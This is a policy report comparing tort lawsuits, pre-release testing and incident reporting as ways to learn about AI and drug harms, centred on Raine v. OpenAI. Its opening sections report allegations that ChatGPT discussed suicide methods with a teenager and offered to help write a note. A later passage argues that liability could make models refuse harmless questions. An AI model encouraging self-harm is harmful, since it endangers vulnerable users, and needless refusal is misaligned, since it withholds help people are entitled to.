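# Lawsuits, pre-release testing and incident reports as ways to learn about AI harms

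## How the law finds out that a product does harm

In the United States, facts about dangerous products reach courts, regulators and the public through three main legal channels. An injured person can sue the maker and obtain its internal documents. A statute can require the maker to test the product before selling it. A statute can also require the maker to tell an authority when something goes wrong. The channels differ in when they begin, who investigates and what they produce. All three now apply to some degree to products built on artificial intelligence (AI).

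Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in Southern California, began using OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025. About a week later his parents got into his phone, expecting to find bullying or trouble on social media, and found months of messages to ChatGPT about suicide. His father told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025, "We only found out by chance" (Raine, 2025, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*). By then the parents had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT drew Adam away from his family, discussed methods with him and offered to help write a note.

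Anyone who wants to act on such a death needs to know four things. The first is whether the product played any part in an injury. The Raines allege that ChatGPT's role would have stayed hidden forever if they had not searched Adam's devices. The Independent reported that OpenAI confirmed the chat logs were accurate but said they lacked the "full context".

Causation is harder to establish. In a November 2025 court filing covered by Insurance Journal (2025), OpenAI said that ChatGPT did not cause the death, that Adam had shown serious risk factors for years before using it, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The complaint includes some of this history, quoting Adam telling ChatGPT that he had felt suicidal since he was about eleven. So the dispute is over what the chatbot added. Lawyers divide such a dispute into general causation (whether a chatbot can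 contribute to a suicide at all) and specific causation (whether this one contributed to this death).

The number of lawsuits doesn't measure how often a product does harm. In November 2025 seven more parties sued OpenAI over deaths or mental health emergencies, according to PolitiFact. The Raines were therefore not alone in their accusation, but calculating a rate also requires the number of users or uses. Raine cited an estimate by Altman that 1,500 people a week might talk to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves. The Los Angeles Times (2025) put the chatbot's weekly users at 700 million, so the estimate comes to about two per million users per week. Even if the estimate is right, it counts people who did both, and nobody can tell from it how many deaths ChatGPT caused or prevented without knowing the suicide rate among similar people who don't use a chatbot.

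The last thing to establish is what the company knew and when. The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, and that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April. A flag doesn't show that an employee read it, and only OpenAI's records and staff can establish whether one did. The rest of this report judges each channel by how well it establishes a harm's existence, cause and frequency, and the company's knowledge of it.

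### From injury to verdict

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for damages. Under negligence, the most general tort, anyone who fails to take reasonable care must pay for the resulting harm. Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product pays even if it took all reasonable care. A failure-to-warn claim alleges that the maker did not tell users about a danger it knew of or could have known of. The Raines plead all three kinds of claim. Their strict liability claims face a threshold problem, because courts have mostly declined to treat software as a "product" unless it is part of a physical one (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*). Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that courts should drop that distinction for AI. She also points out that "strict" is a loose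 label for design claims, since most courts now have the jury weigh a design's risks against its benefits.

The type of claim affects what a lawsuit reveals. Under pure strict liability, a court needs only to observe the harm, but under negligence it must also determine how much care was due and how much the defendant took (Shavell 2008, *Liability for Accidents*). A negligence claim therefore brings out evidence about the company's own decisions. So does a failure-to-warn claim, which depends largely on what the company knew.

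Before a lawsuit can begin, a victim or relative has to connect the injury with the product and find a lawyer who thinks the case is worth the cost. The lawyer then files a complaint, which sets out the allegations and is normally public. At this stage the plaintiffs have only the evidence they could gather themselves. When the Raines sued OpenAI, they had the chat logs, press reports about the company's safety testing and its own publications, and no court had tested the conclusions they drew from this material.

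The defendant often responds with a motion to dismiss. The judge then assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim, so a ruling at this stage can settle a point of law but establishes no facts about the product. In an earlier suit against another chatbot company, Character.AI, the judge let most of the family's claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

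If the claim survives, discovery can proceed, and each side can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Most of what outsiders learn about what a company knew comes from discovery, through internal messages, test results and testimony from the people who chose the launch date. The public may see little of this material, because a judge can issue a protective order to keep it confidential. Expert witnesses then give evidence on causation, and the judge decides whether their methods are sound enough for a jury to hear their testimony.

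Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before a final judgment, and that the rest can take several years or even decades from filing to reach one. A settlement pays the plaintiff but can leave the question of cause unresolved.

A state attorney general can get the same documents without waiting for a victim. State consumer-protection statutes forbid unfair or deceptive business practices, and the attorney general can sue under them on the public's behalf, with the same powers of discovery as a private plaintiff. A misleading statement about safety can be enough to win, even if nobody can prove an injury. Many attorneys general can also demand documents before filing a suit. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the Texas attorney general was investigating Meta and Character.AI in August 2025. Such a case can begin without a family looking through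 a phone, but an official has to choose the right target.

### Tests before release and reports after it

Tort law works ex post, meaning it applies after someone has suffered harm. An ex ante rule applies earlier. A pre-deployment requirement is an ex ante rule under which a developer must test a system, document it or get approval for it before release. The regulator or the company first decides which harms to look for and what result is good enough. The company or an outside tester then runs the product under controlled conditions and records what happens. The results go to the regulator or into the company's files, and the regulator or the company decides whether to release, restrict or hold back the product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs the best-known scheme. It requires drug makers to submit clinical trial evidence and reviews a drug's risks and benefits before it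 goes on sale.

Testing can show how often a product fails, which lawsuits cannot, because the tester knows how many trials there were. But that rate may not hold outside the conditions of the test. The Raines point to a document that OpenAI published in August 2025 alongside a later model, GPT-5. On their reading, GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100 percent on requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked a single question, but 73.5 percent when the conversation ran for several turns. Adam's own conversations went on for months. Sharkey describes the same difficulty with drugs, where new evidence of risk is almost certain to appear once a larger and more varied population takes the drug, however thorough the trials were.

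Incident reporting covers the period after release. A statute or regulation defines which events must be reported and sets a deadline, as California's SB 53 does for the developers of the most powerful AI models. An employee or a monitoring system has to detect an event, and someone has to decide that it fits the definition. The company then reports to the authority, which can compare reports from different firms, ask questions, investigate or publish. The duty can extend to near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, over which usually nobody can sue. Its weakness is that the company controls all the first steps. Where no duty exists, the company can keep what it sees to itself. Raine testified, for example, that OpenAI does not tell parents, the authorities or regulators about users whose messages its systems flag for suicide.

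Drug law combines all these channels. Sharkey describes a loop in which the threat of lawsuits pushes manufacturers to keep studying a drug already on sale, and they bring what they learn to the FDA, which can then impose new requirements. She calls this role of liability "information-forcing", a term for any legal rule that makes a company gather or reveal facts it otherwise would not.

### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

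The economist Steven Shavell gave the standard account of when to rely on lawsuits and when on safety rules. He starts with a model in which a company spends *x* on care, and an accident that costs the victims *h* happens with probability *p(x)*, which falls as *x* rises. Society does best when the total, *x + p(x)h*, is as low as possible. If the company must pay *h* whenever an accident happens, its own expected cost equals that total, so it chooses the level of care that is best for society without any official having to know that level in advance.

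Real liability falls short of this, and so does real regulation. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four things that decide between them:

1. Who knows more about the risk. If the company understands its product better than any official does, it makes sense to leave the precautions to the company and hold it to the cost of its mistakes. If the authority knows more, a rule does better.
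2. Whether the injurer can pay. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so harm beyond that point gives it no further reason for care. Van der Merwe and colleagues apply this to AI disasters whose damages would exceed a developer's entire worth.
3. Whether the injurer can escape suit. If a company pays for only a fraction *q* of the harm it does, its expected bill for an accident is *qh*. Courts could in principle correct for this by awarding *h/q*, so that a company that pays in one case out of four would owe four times the harm. But to know *q* a court would need to know about the harms that nobody noticed.
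4. Administrative cost. The liability system spends money only when harm occurs, while a regulator spends it all the time. Lawsuits are expensive, though. Shavell cites estimates of a dollar or more in costs for every dollar that reaches a victim, and nobody sues over a harm smaller than the cost of suing, even where a cheap precaution would have prevented it.

Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), concludes that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both is generally best. The factors for choosing between them can conflict, as they do when a death involves a chatbot. OpenAI knows far more about ChatGPT than any official does, and it could pay damages for a single death, both of which favour liability. But if a family has to find the evidence by chance, the company may have a high chance of escaping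 a lawsuit, which favours regulation.

Shavell's comparison treats what companies and the regulator know about risks as fixed. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), an early version of the model, assumes that companies know perfectly the risks they create and that the regulator knows less. This assumption fits a new technology poorly. What OpenAI knew about long conversations with GPT-4o depended partly on which tests it had chosen to run, and the law can change that choice.

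Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, showed that strict liability can lead a company to gather the right amount of information about its risks, since it bears the cost of the harm in any case. But this result covers only what a company learns for itself. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects the prospect of liability to discourage AI developers from investigating new risks and from disclosing them. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that court errors make lawsuits an unpredictable risk for firms, so society can benefit from finding out in advance how risky firms are and setting standards accordingly. These arguments imply that the law itself affects Shavell's first factor, which raises the question of how each regime changes what companies,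 officials and the public know.

### Measuring speed and accuracy

Measuring how quickly a harm is discovered requires three delays, counted from the first injury until the company knows of the harm, until a public authority knows, and until the public can know. Adam died on April 11, 2025, and the complaint became public 137 days later, on August 26. The complaint also put the allegations before a court, but not before any safety regulator with a duty to investigate them. When the company knew is disputed. If the Raines are right about the flags, OpenAI's software had detected signs of danger about four months before Adam died, so the company in some sense had the information before the first injury. The 137-day delay is for one death, and the delay for the product as a whole was longer if an earlier death involving ChatGPT went unnoticed.

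A channel's accuracy depends on how many false alarms it raises and how many real harms it misses. A false alarm attributes a harm to a product that did not cause it. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. The Raines allege that OpenAI's software scored 181 of Adam's messages above 50 percent confidence for self-harm and only 23 above 90 percent. A company that acted at the lower threshold would identify more people like Adam, but would also act on many users who were in no danger. Some cases would be missed at any threshold, since the same software allegedly gave the last photograph he uploaded a self-harm score of zero. An investigator can count false alarms by following up each alarm, but counting missed harms requires a second source, such as death records or one of the other channels.

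## The case for learning through lawsuits

A product's maker knows how it built the product and what its tests found, and injured users know what happened to them, but a regulator often starts with neither kind of information. Supporters of tort law think lawsuits can get this information to the people who need it. Some add that the threat of a suit makes a company act on what it knows even if nobody else ever learns it.

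### Lawsuits before there are rules

In *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, Sharkey (2024) argues that lawsuits matter most in a "transitional period", when a risky technology has arrived but nobody knows enough to write good rules for it. Regulators who act during this period have to guess, and may block useful products or miss the real danger, but waiting leaves people unprotected. Courts can start without a general theory of the risk because people who have been harmed bring them cases about particular injuries. Different courts try different remedies, and lawmakers can later turn the ones that work into uniform rules. Sharkey quotes Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Califf thought they had to be regulated and that the leading companies agreed, but said even those companies "don't really have good suggestions now on how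 to do it".

Sharkey's historical example is fracking, in which energy companies pump fluid into shale at high pressure to release oil and gas. When it began, nobody knew how much it would contaminate groundwater or damage health, so early rules would have been guesswork. But she doesn't name a fracking hazard that a lawsuit revealed. Thomas Merrill, a law professor who commented on her paper, pointed out that many of the feared risks never materialised, and thought the United States had done better by trying fracking first than Europe had by regulating first. If so, the example supports waiting to regulate, but doesn't show how much anyone learned from the lawsuits.

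Sharkey's stronger example is the feedback loop in drug law. She thinks a maker's duty to keep studying its product can continue even after others have changed it. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*, the Supreme Court held that a company that had sold bare-metal turbines could be liable for failing to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. She infers that an AI developer must keep studying a model after testing and releasing it, even if someone else modifies it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, already recommends continuous monitoring of AI products in use, and liability would give companies a financial reason to do it.

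Sharkey says this describes the present arrangement and accepts that regulators might one day monitor products themselves, so her argument weakens as other ways of learning about harms improve. California's SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act now require developers of the most powerful models to publish safety protocols and report incidents. But Ramakrishnan still describes advance regulation of these models as "anemic", so the transition Sharkey described in 2024 is at most partly over.

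### What plaintiffs can do that agencies can't

Wagner (2006), in *When All Else Fails*, argues that litigation is sometimes the only way to make a product safer when its manufacturer conceals the information needed to judge it. In such cases, the common view that regulators are better than courts at making risky products safe can fail. Without litigation, she writes, people might still be using products now known to be exceedingly dangerous. Her claim is limited to concealment, and it helps little when a company never investigated its product's risks, because plaintiffs then have no studies to obtain.

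A private lawyer can succeed where an agency has failed partly because the search for harmful products is decentralised. An agency has to decide which products to investigate, often before it has much evidence about any of them. Injured people start with an injury and trace it back to a product, and thousands of them can do so at once without anyone's permission.

They can also afford to investigate, because American injury lawyers usually work for a contingency fee, a share of the award if they win and nothing if they lose. Suppose a lawyer would take a third of a $3 million award and has a 30 percent chance of winning. The expected fee is $300,000, so it can make sense to spend up to that amount on documents and experts. If ten clients have the same injury, much of that work serves all ten. But a $3,000 loss at the same odds justifies only $300 of work. Contingency fees therefore lead lawyers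 to investigate severe injuries, or smaller ones that they can combine in a single case.

Discovery gives a plaintiff's lawyer powers similar to those regulators often have, but the lawyer can concentrate on one defendant while regulators must watch a whole industry. Each side also pays experts to find mistakes in the other's analysis, and the plaintiff's experts may be the first people to read a company's internal safety study with that aim.

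Ramakrishnan expects lawyers to investigate more thoroughly when they must prove negligence. He cites Conor Dwyer Reynolds's study of car recalls, which found evidence that private litigators play a "direct, investigatory role" in starting them. Reynolds attributes this to the legal test for defective designs, which asks whether a design's risks outweigh its benefits. To show that they do, plaintiffs usually hire an engineer to examine the design closely. The study is better evidence than a general argument about incentives, but cars have a federal regulator that can order a recall once someone brings it the facts, and general-purpose chatbots have no equivalent.

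Publicity about a lawsuit can bring out more cases, because other people learn that their own injury may have the same cause. The seven parties who sued OpenAI after the Raines fit this pattern, though some of them might have sued anyway. Publicity can also damage the company's reputation, which some studies that Ramakrishnan cites found to be a stronger deterrent than the money.

Expert evidence is the weakest part of this process for AI. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading developers founded many of the independent organisations that test their models, and that these founders may still hold shares in the developers. The organisations also need the developers' permission to use the models. A plaintiff could obtain all the right documents and still find no one able and willing to explain them to a jury.

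Ramakrishnan proposes letting a jury infer negligence from a clear malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging a user to commit suicide, without further proof of what the developer did wrong. This is bad for public knowledge, because a plaintiff who can win without investigating has less reason to investigate. He accepts this drawback because he thinks it wrong to make someone with a good claim pay for an inquiry that benefits everyone else, and he expects lawyers to keep looking for evidence of bad conduct because it raises damages. In support, he notes that the Raines and later plaintiffs allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. The allegation shows that plaintiffs want such evidence, but it is weak proof that lawsuits produce it, since the Raines filed before discovery and drew on press reports.

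### *Wyeth v. Levine*

The best-known judicial argument for lawsuits is in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine sought treatment for a migraine in 2000, and a physician's assistant gave her Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug, by "IV push", which means injecting it from a syringe straight into a vein. The drug entered an artery instead, causing gangrene, and Levine lost her forearm. A Vermont jury found that the manufacturer, Wyeth, had not warned adequately about this method. Wyeth argued that federal law barred the claim because the FDA had approved the label.

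The Court sided with Levine. It reasoned that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, that manufacturers knew more about their drugs than the agency did, especially after sales began, and that state suits "uncover unknown drug hazards". Compensation also gives injured people a reason to come forward with what they know. The Court cited three reports from 2006 and 2007 as evidence of the FDA's weakness. The Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that favours strong regulation, cites a medical journal article's finding that FDA action on drug labels often trails the evidence by several years.

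Levine's own case is an awkward example of a lawsuit revealing an unknown hazard, because doctors already knew that Phenergan could cause gangrene. In the 1960s, they published reports of gangrene after Phenergan injections. Justice Samuel Alito's dissent describes a meeting in August 1975 at which FDA officials, who knew of five amputations, proposed that the drug should not be used in a syringe system made for IV push. By 2000, when Levine was injured, the label warned of gangrene in capital letters. The majority thought the FDA had paid little attention to the particular risk of IV push, while Alito thought the agency had weighed the risk and accepted it.

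The same dissent contains better evidence for the majority's general claim. According to a Wyeth memo about the 1975 meeting, an FDA official said the agency's concern arose from malpractice lawsuits over IV push. The suits against doctors apparently helped alert the regulator to the danger, and stronger warnings followed. This resembles Sharkey's feedback loop, although the medical journals published the information first.

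The Court's sentence about unknown hazards was a premise in an argument over whether federal law displaced state law, and the justices did not count how often lawsuits had uncovered such hazards. Justice Stephen Breyer, who agreed with the result, wrote more cautiously that state tort law will "sometimes" help the FDA uncover them. He added that it might also interfere with the agency's choice of warnings, or raise prices so much that some patients could not get the drugs they need. Alito objected that juries see the patient who was harmed but none of the patients who benefited.

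### Making developers use what they know

Law professor Gabriel Weil makes a different argument in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), one that doesn't depend on court cases revealing information. He contrasts AI with carbon emissions. A government can tax carbon because it can estimate the damage that an extra ton does, but it has no similar estimate for a developer's decision to train a model in a certain way or release it a month early. Weil proposes what Shavell recommends for any company that understands its risks better than officials do, which is to make the company pay for the harm it causes and let it choose the precautions.

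Weil favors strict liability, partly because he thinks it would make developers look for precautions that don't yet exist. Regulations and negligence standards mostly require them to follow established practice, and no established practice makes very capable AI systems reliably safe. He adds that a jury judges the risk after a system has failed and can use the failure as evidence, whereas a regulator has to judge earlier, with less evidence. He wants legislatures to set the liability rules, because developers respond to the liability they expect and court precedents may come too late. He would also require insurance. A developer would then have to persuade an insurer that its system was safe enough to cover, so at least one outsider could ask for evidence.

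If a developer finds a danger and quietly fixes it, Weil's mechanism has worked, but regulators and rival companies have learned nothing. The better liability prevents injuries, the fewer lawsuits there are to generate the information Sharkey wants. Evidence that liability makes products safer therefore doesn't show that it informs anyone outside the company.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability for foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Much of their benefit goes to people who never pay the developer, so a developer that pays for every harm but collects only part of the benefit will be too cautious. He gives the example of a user who asks what dose of a common medicine is safe. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, it will make the model refuse far too often. Weil would address this with subsidies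 for beneficial AI. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not remove the incentive to refuse, and that the government would have to subsidize particular capabilities in particular circumstances.

Negligence also covers more ground than product liability. It can apply to harm from a model that the developer gave away or used only internally, or that thieves stole, so a plaintiff could investigate decisions that never led to a sale. Still, Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence is qualified. In 2024 he suggested that detailed advance rules might be premature. By 2026 he thought them urgent, because highly dangerous capabilities had begun to emerge and because liability can discourage developers from investigating risks.

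### Objections from both directions

Some critics think lawsuits do too little. Van der Merwe and colleagues, whose 2024 article Weil was answering, give tort law an "important, albeit subsidiary" role and would choose regulation if they had to choose one. They acknowledge that courts can adapt case by case to a fast-moving technology, and that an industry will find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. But finding harms through lawsuits depends on victims who know what hurt them. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Election interference may leave nobody with an injury that a court can compensate.

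Weil concedes the point about elections, and adds that no court could trace an injury back to a company whose published model only pushed its rivals to hurry. He still wants liability to play the central role, because regulators have to estimate the same risks, and do so earlier. This is a good argument against rules that require an official to decide how safe is safe enough, but a weaker one against a rule that only requires companies to report what they have seen.

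Other critics think courts will do too much, and do it badly. Kevin Frazier, an AI and law fellow at the University of Texas at Austin, supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. Weil (2025) reports Frazier's reasons in *The case for AI liability*: norms for AI are still forming, judges and state governments lack technical expertise, and developers would face dozens of inconsistent regimes. Weil argues that unsettled norms are a reason to favor liability. Legislators have to agree on how dangerous AI is before they can pass a strict rule, but a court can compensate an injured person while everyone still disagrees. As for expertise and inconsistency, strict liability doesn't require a judge to define careful AI development, so states have no standard of care to define differently.

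Strict liability is only a partial answer. A court must still decide whether the product caused the injury, which is the hard question in the Raines' case. Strict liability can also reduce what a trial reveals. Under a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, a victim could recover from a developer by showing that what the AI system did would be a tort if a person had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the system intended or could have foreseen it. The victim would have little need to find out what the developer knew.

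*America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership*, from the free-market think tank the R Street Institute, disputes the idea that courts are informative. It calls litigation "opaque, delayed, and backward-looking". It argues that the cases that survive are a biased sample, that confidentiality agreements often hide what they reveal, and that the technology has changed by the time a court sets a precedent. It also argues that vague duties of care push developers towards excessive caution and favour companies that can afford large legal teams. R Street estimates that lawyers' fees and administration take 70 to 80 cents of every dollar spent on tort, or between $2.30 and $4 for each dollar that reaches a victim, which is well above the estimates that Shavell cited. Some of this money pays for the investigations that supporters value, but R Street doesn't say how much.

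R Street also notes that arbitration clauses and limits on class actions keep many consumer claims out of court. This is in tension with its warning about a flood of suits, but such barriers are a serious problem for anyone who relies on suits to find harms. R Street's own programme includes testing protocols and incident reporting, so it shares the aim of getting facts out but objects to using courts to do it.

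American software has largely escaped tort liability so far, and Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, worries that exposure to it could end the industry's dynamism. He would let companies avoid liability by following agreed standards, or let developers and business customers divide the risk by contract. A reader commented on his essay that bystanders never signed a contract and must bear the loss if a careless developer doesn't. Ball's contracts could include compensation for bystanders, but bystanders would have no say in the terms. He also accepts that customers would need published facts about a model's reliability and security before they could judge a contract, so his proposal would replace discovery in lawsuits with a disclosure requirement.

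Evidence from older products gives the sceptics some support. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that product liability may add little to safety for many products because market pressure and regulation already push manufacturers to be careful, and they point to empirical studies of several widely sold products. But customers can't punish a company for dangers they don't know about, and those are the dangers Wagner's argument concerns. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* (2012) is harder to reconcile with Sharkey's view. It finds that liability sometimes fosters new safety measures, but that courts handle uncertainty poorly and are especially hard on new products with uncertain risks, the products for which Sharkey thinks lawsuits are most useful. Both could be right if a lawsuit can bring out good evidence about a new product and still end in a bad verdict.

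### A prediction that product history can test

If lawsuits find harms that other channels miss, we should be able to find hazards for which plaintiffs' lawyers obtained evidence before any regulator had a usable record. A usable record identifies the product and the kind of injury well enough for an official to open an investigation. Thousands of unsorted complaints might not qualify, even if they contained that information.

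Checking the prediction requires comparing the date of the first suit with the date an agency first had a usable record of the hazard. If the record came first, the suit didn't discover the hazard, though it may still have won compensation or forced the agency to act. The Phenergan result is mixed. Levine's suit came decades too late to count as discovery. Earlier malpractice suits seem to have alerted the FDA to the danger, but journals had already described it. The prediction is most likely to fail where companies must report injuries promptly, because regulators should then usually have a record before anyone sues.

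## The case for testing before release

The main reason to make companies test a product before they sell it is that testing can begin before anyone is injured, while a lawsuit can't. Testers also control the conditions. They can run a thousand similar conversations on two versions of a chatbot and compare how often each one gives dangerous advice, whereas the Raines had the chat logs of one user, who had already died.

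American drug law is the most developed example of this approach, and it grew out of two disasters.

### Elixir sulfanilamide and thalidomide

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections, as a liquid. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity, which no law required it to test. The elixir killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). A few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger, as would a search of the medical journals, which had already published reports that the solvent was toxic.

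Doctors noticed the deaths quickly. Massengill sent out its first shipments in early September, and by October 11 physicians in Tulsa had alerted the American Medical Association, whose laboratory identified the poison. The deaths were easier to notice because the victims had the same symptoms of kidney failure and died within about three weeks. Finding all the victims was harder, because some doctors didn't want to admit prescribing the elixir. One in South Carolina told an inspector that he had given it to only five people and that none had died, but four of his patients had died. Testing for the poison before release would not have depended on doctors admitting what they had prescribed.

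Congress responded with a 1938 law that required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. But a company could start selling the drug if the FDA did not act within 60 days, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012).

In September 1960, Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the FDA, received an application from the drug company Merrell to sell a sleeping pill called thalidomide. Her supervisors expected an easy case. In an oral history for the FDA, Kelsey recalls that many of the doctors' reports in the application were "more testimonials than scientific studies". She and the two colleagues who reviewed the chemistry and the animal work all found gaps, so the agency asked for more evidence. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for some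 time. If the drug could do that to an adult, she thought, it might also harm a fetus exposed for months. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy and was unwilling to do another study, but it offered to add a warning to the label that the effects in pregnancy were unknown. In November 1961 Merrell told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing the drug because of a possible link to birth defects.

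Thalidomide is a famous success for regulation before sale, even though no pre-release test found the danger. Animals tolerated large doses of the drug. Kelsey says her objections were largely theoretical and rested on the lack of evidence that it was safe. According to the FDA, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to birth defects after seeing clusters of rare cases, and thousands of babies were eventually found to be affected. Americans avoided most of the harm because Merrell had to prove the drug was safe and an official could keep refusing to approve it. If the law had required only disclosure, Merrell's proposed label might have satisfied it.

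The protection was incomplete. Merrell had distributed thalidomide to about 1,200 American doctors and told some of them not to worry much about keeping records. One of its investigators had delivered deformed babies before anyone connected them with the drug. The FDA links 17 such births in the United States to thalidomide. Merrell called this distribution clinical research, but without records nobody could calculate how often the drug did harm.

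In 1962 Congress ended the rule that let a company sell a new drug if the FDA hadn't objected within 60 days. Companies now needed the FDA's approval first. They also had to show in well-controlled studies that the drug worked, and to report serious side effects once it was on sale.

### What a controlled trial can show about cause

When a patient dies after taking a drug, the death is stronger evidence against the drug if similar patients rarely die without it. According to FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), a guide for drug makers, severe liver injury so rarely happens by itself that a few well-documented cases are a warning sign even without a comparison group. The guide contrasts this with sudden death among people with heart disease, which is common enough that researchers need a comparison group to detect an increase.

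Suppose that 2 percent of patients with some heart condition die suddenly each year, and that a new drug raises this to 3 percent. Of 10,000 patients who take the drug for a year, 300 die, but 200 of them would have died without it. A doctor reading the 300 files could not tell which 100 deaths the drug caused. A controlled trial can still detect the drug's effect, because it assigns patients at random to the drug or a placebo, so that apart from the treatment the groups differ only by chance. If 300 of 10,000 patients die in the drug group and 200 of 10,000 in the placebo group, the drug very probably caused the difference, which is strong evidence of general causation. Specific causation remains uncertain, since the chance that the drug caused any particular death in the drug group is only one in three.

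Suicide among people who already feel suicidal is more like the heart deaths than the liver injuries. Adam Raine's chat logs record one case in great detail, but they can't show what would have happened to him without ChatGPT. A trial that assigned suicidal teenagers to an untested chatbot would be hard to defend. A developer could more reasonably assign users at random to two versions of a chatbot, one of which cuts off long conversations about self-harm, and compare what happens to them. It would need data on hospital visits and deaths, which chat logs may not include.

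### The limits of a clean result

A test that finds no harm still can't prove that the rate of harm is zero. If each user independently has a probability *p* of suffering the harm, the chance that all *n* users in a trial escape it is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. To find the highest rate that is still consistent with a clean result at the usual 95 percent level, we set this chance to 5 percent:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

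Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If no one in a trial of 3,000 people suffers a particular harm, the trial rules out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. A trial of that size would miss a harm that affects 1 person in 2,000 about 22 percent of the time. MDedge reports that most of the trials on which drug approvals are based enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. For drugs taken long-term for non-life-threatening conditions, the FDA's guide generally recommends giving the drug to 1,500 people, but only 100 of them for a full year. If a harm takes a year to appear and none of those 100 people suffers it, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent.

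The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out. If 150 of the 3,000 people in a trial are teenagers and none is harmed, the upper bound on the risk to teenagers is 1 in 50.

A harm too rare for a trial to detect can still injure many people. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in 2025, so a harm that affected 1 in 2,000 of them would have affected 350,000 people. At Altman's estimated rate of about two suicides per million users per week, a researcher would have to follow about 1.5 million users for a week to have a 95 percent chance of observing at least one, and could learn very little from one death about whether the chatbot contributed.

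AI developers can simulate a million conversations far more easily than a drug company can recruit a million patients. If none of the million goes wrong, the upper bound on the failure rate falls to 3 in a million. But the formula assumes the simulated conversations are a random sample of real ones. If the simulated users are calmer than real users, or stop after five messages, the bound doesn't apply to the people most at risk.

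### Safety problems after approval

Downing and colleagues measured how often drugs have safety problems that testing before approval misses. They followed all 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. According to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017), 32 percent had at least one later safety event, which the researchers defined as a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a drug label) or an FDA safety communication. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

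Only 3 of the 123 events were withdrawals, and in most of the others the FDA added information about a drug that stayed on sale, so the study doesn't show that a third of the approvals were mistakes. It also couldn't show how many dangerous drugs testing had kept off the market, because it included only approved drugs. But it does show that the FDA often learned about important risks only after years of use. A delay that long would be worse for AI, because a developer may replace a model several times in four years. By the time anyone established that a model was harmful, the company might have retired it and released successors with the same fault.

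A more recent study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, found later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs that went through a faster approval process, with a median delay of 2.2 years. It counts any new warning on the label, which is a lower threshold than Downing's, and only six of the drugs received a new boxed warning. The result therefore does not by itself show that less testing leads to more surprises.

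Sharkey thinks the FDA should respond to AI by shifting effort from approving products before sale to monitoring them afterwards. By October 2023, the agency had authorized 692 medical devices that use AI. At first it accepted only "locked" algorithms, which don't change with use. A test of a locked algorithm is still accurate a year later, which may not be true for a system that keeps learning.

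### What AI law requires before release

California, New York and Illinois have laws for the largest AI developers, but no US state requires developers to get official approval before releasing a general-purpose model.

California's SB 53, which took effect at the start of 2026, mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what precautions it then takes and how it uses outside testers. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes the risk assessments it carried out under the framework and their results. The law doesn't prescribe particular standards for these disclosures, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Before passing the bill, legislators removed a requirement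 for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

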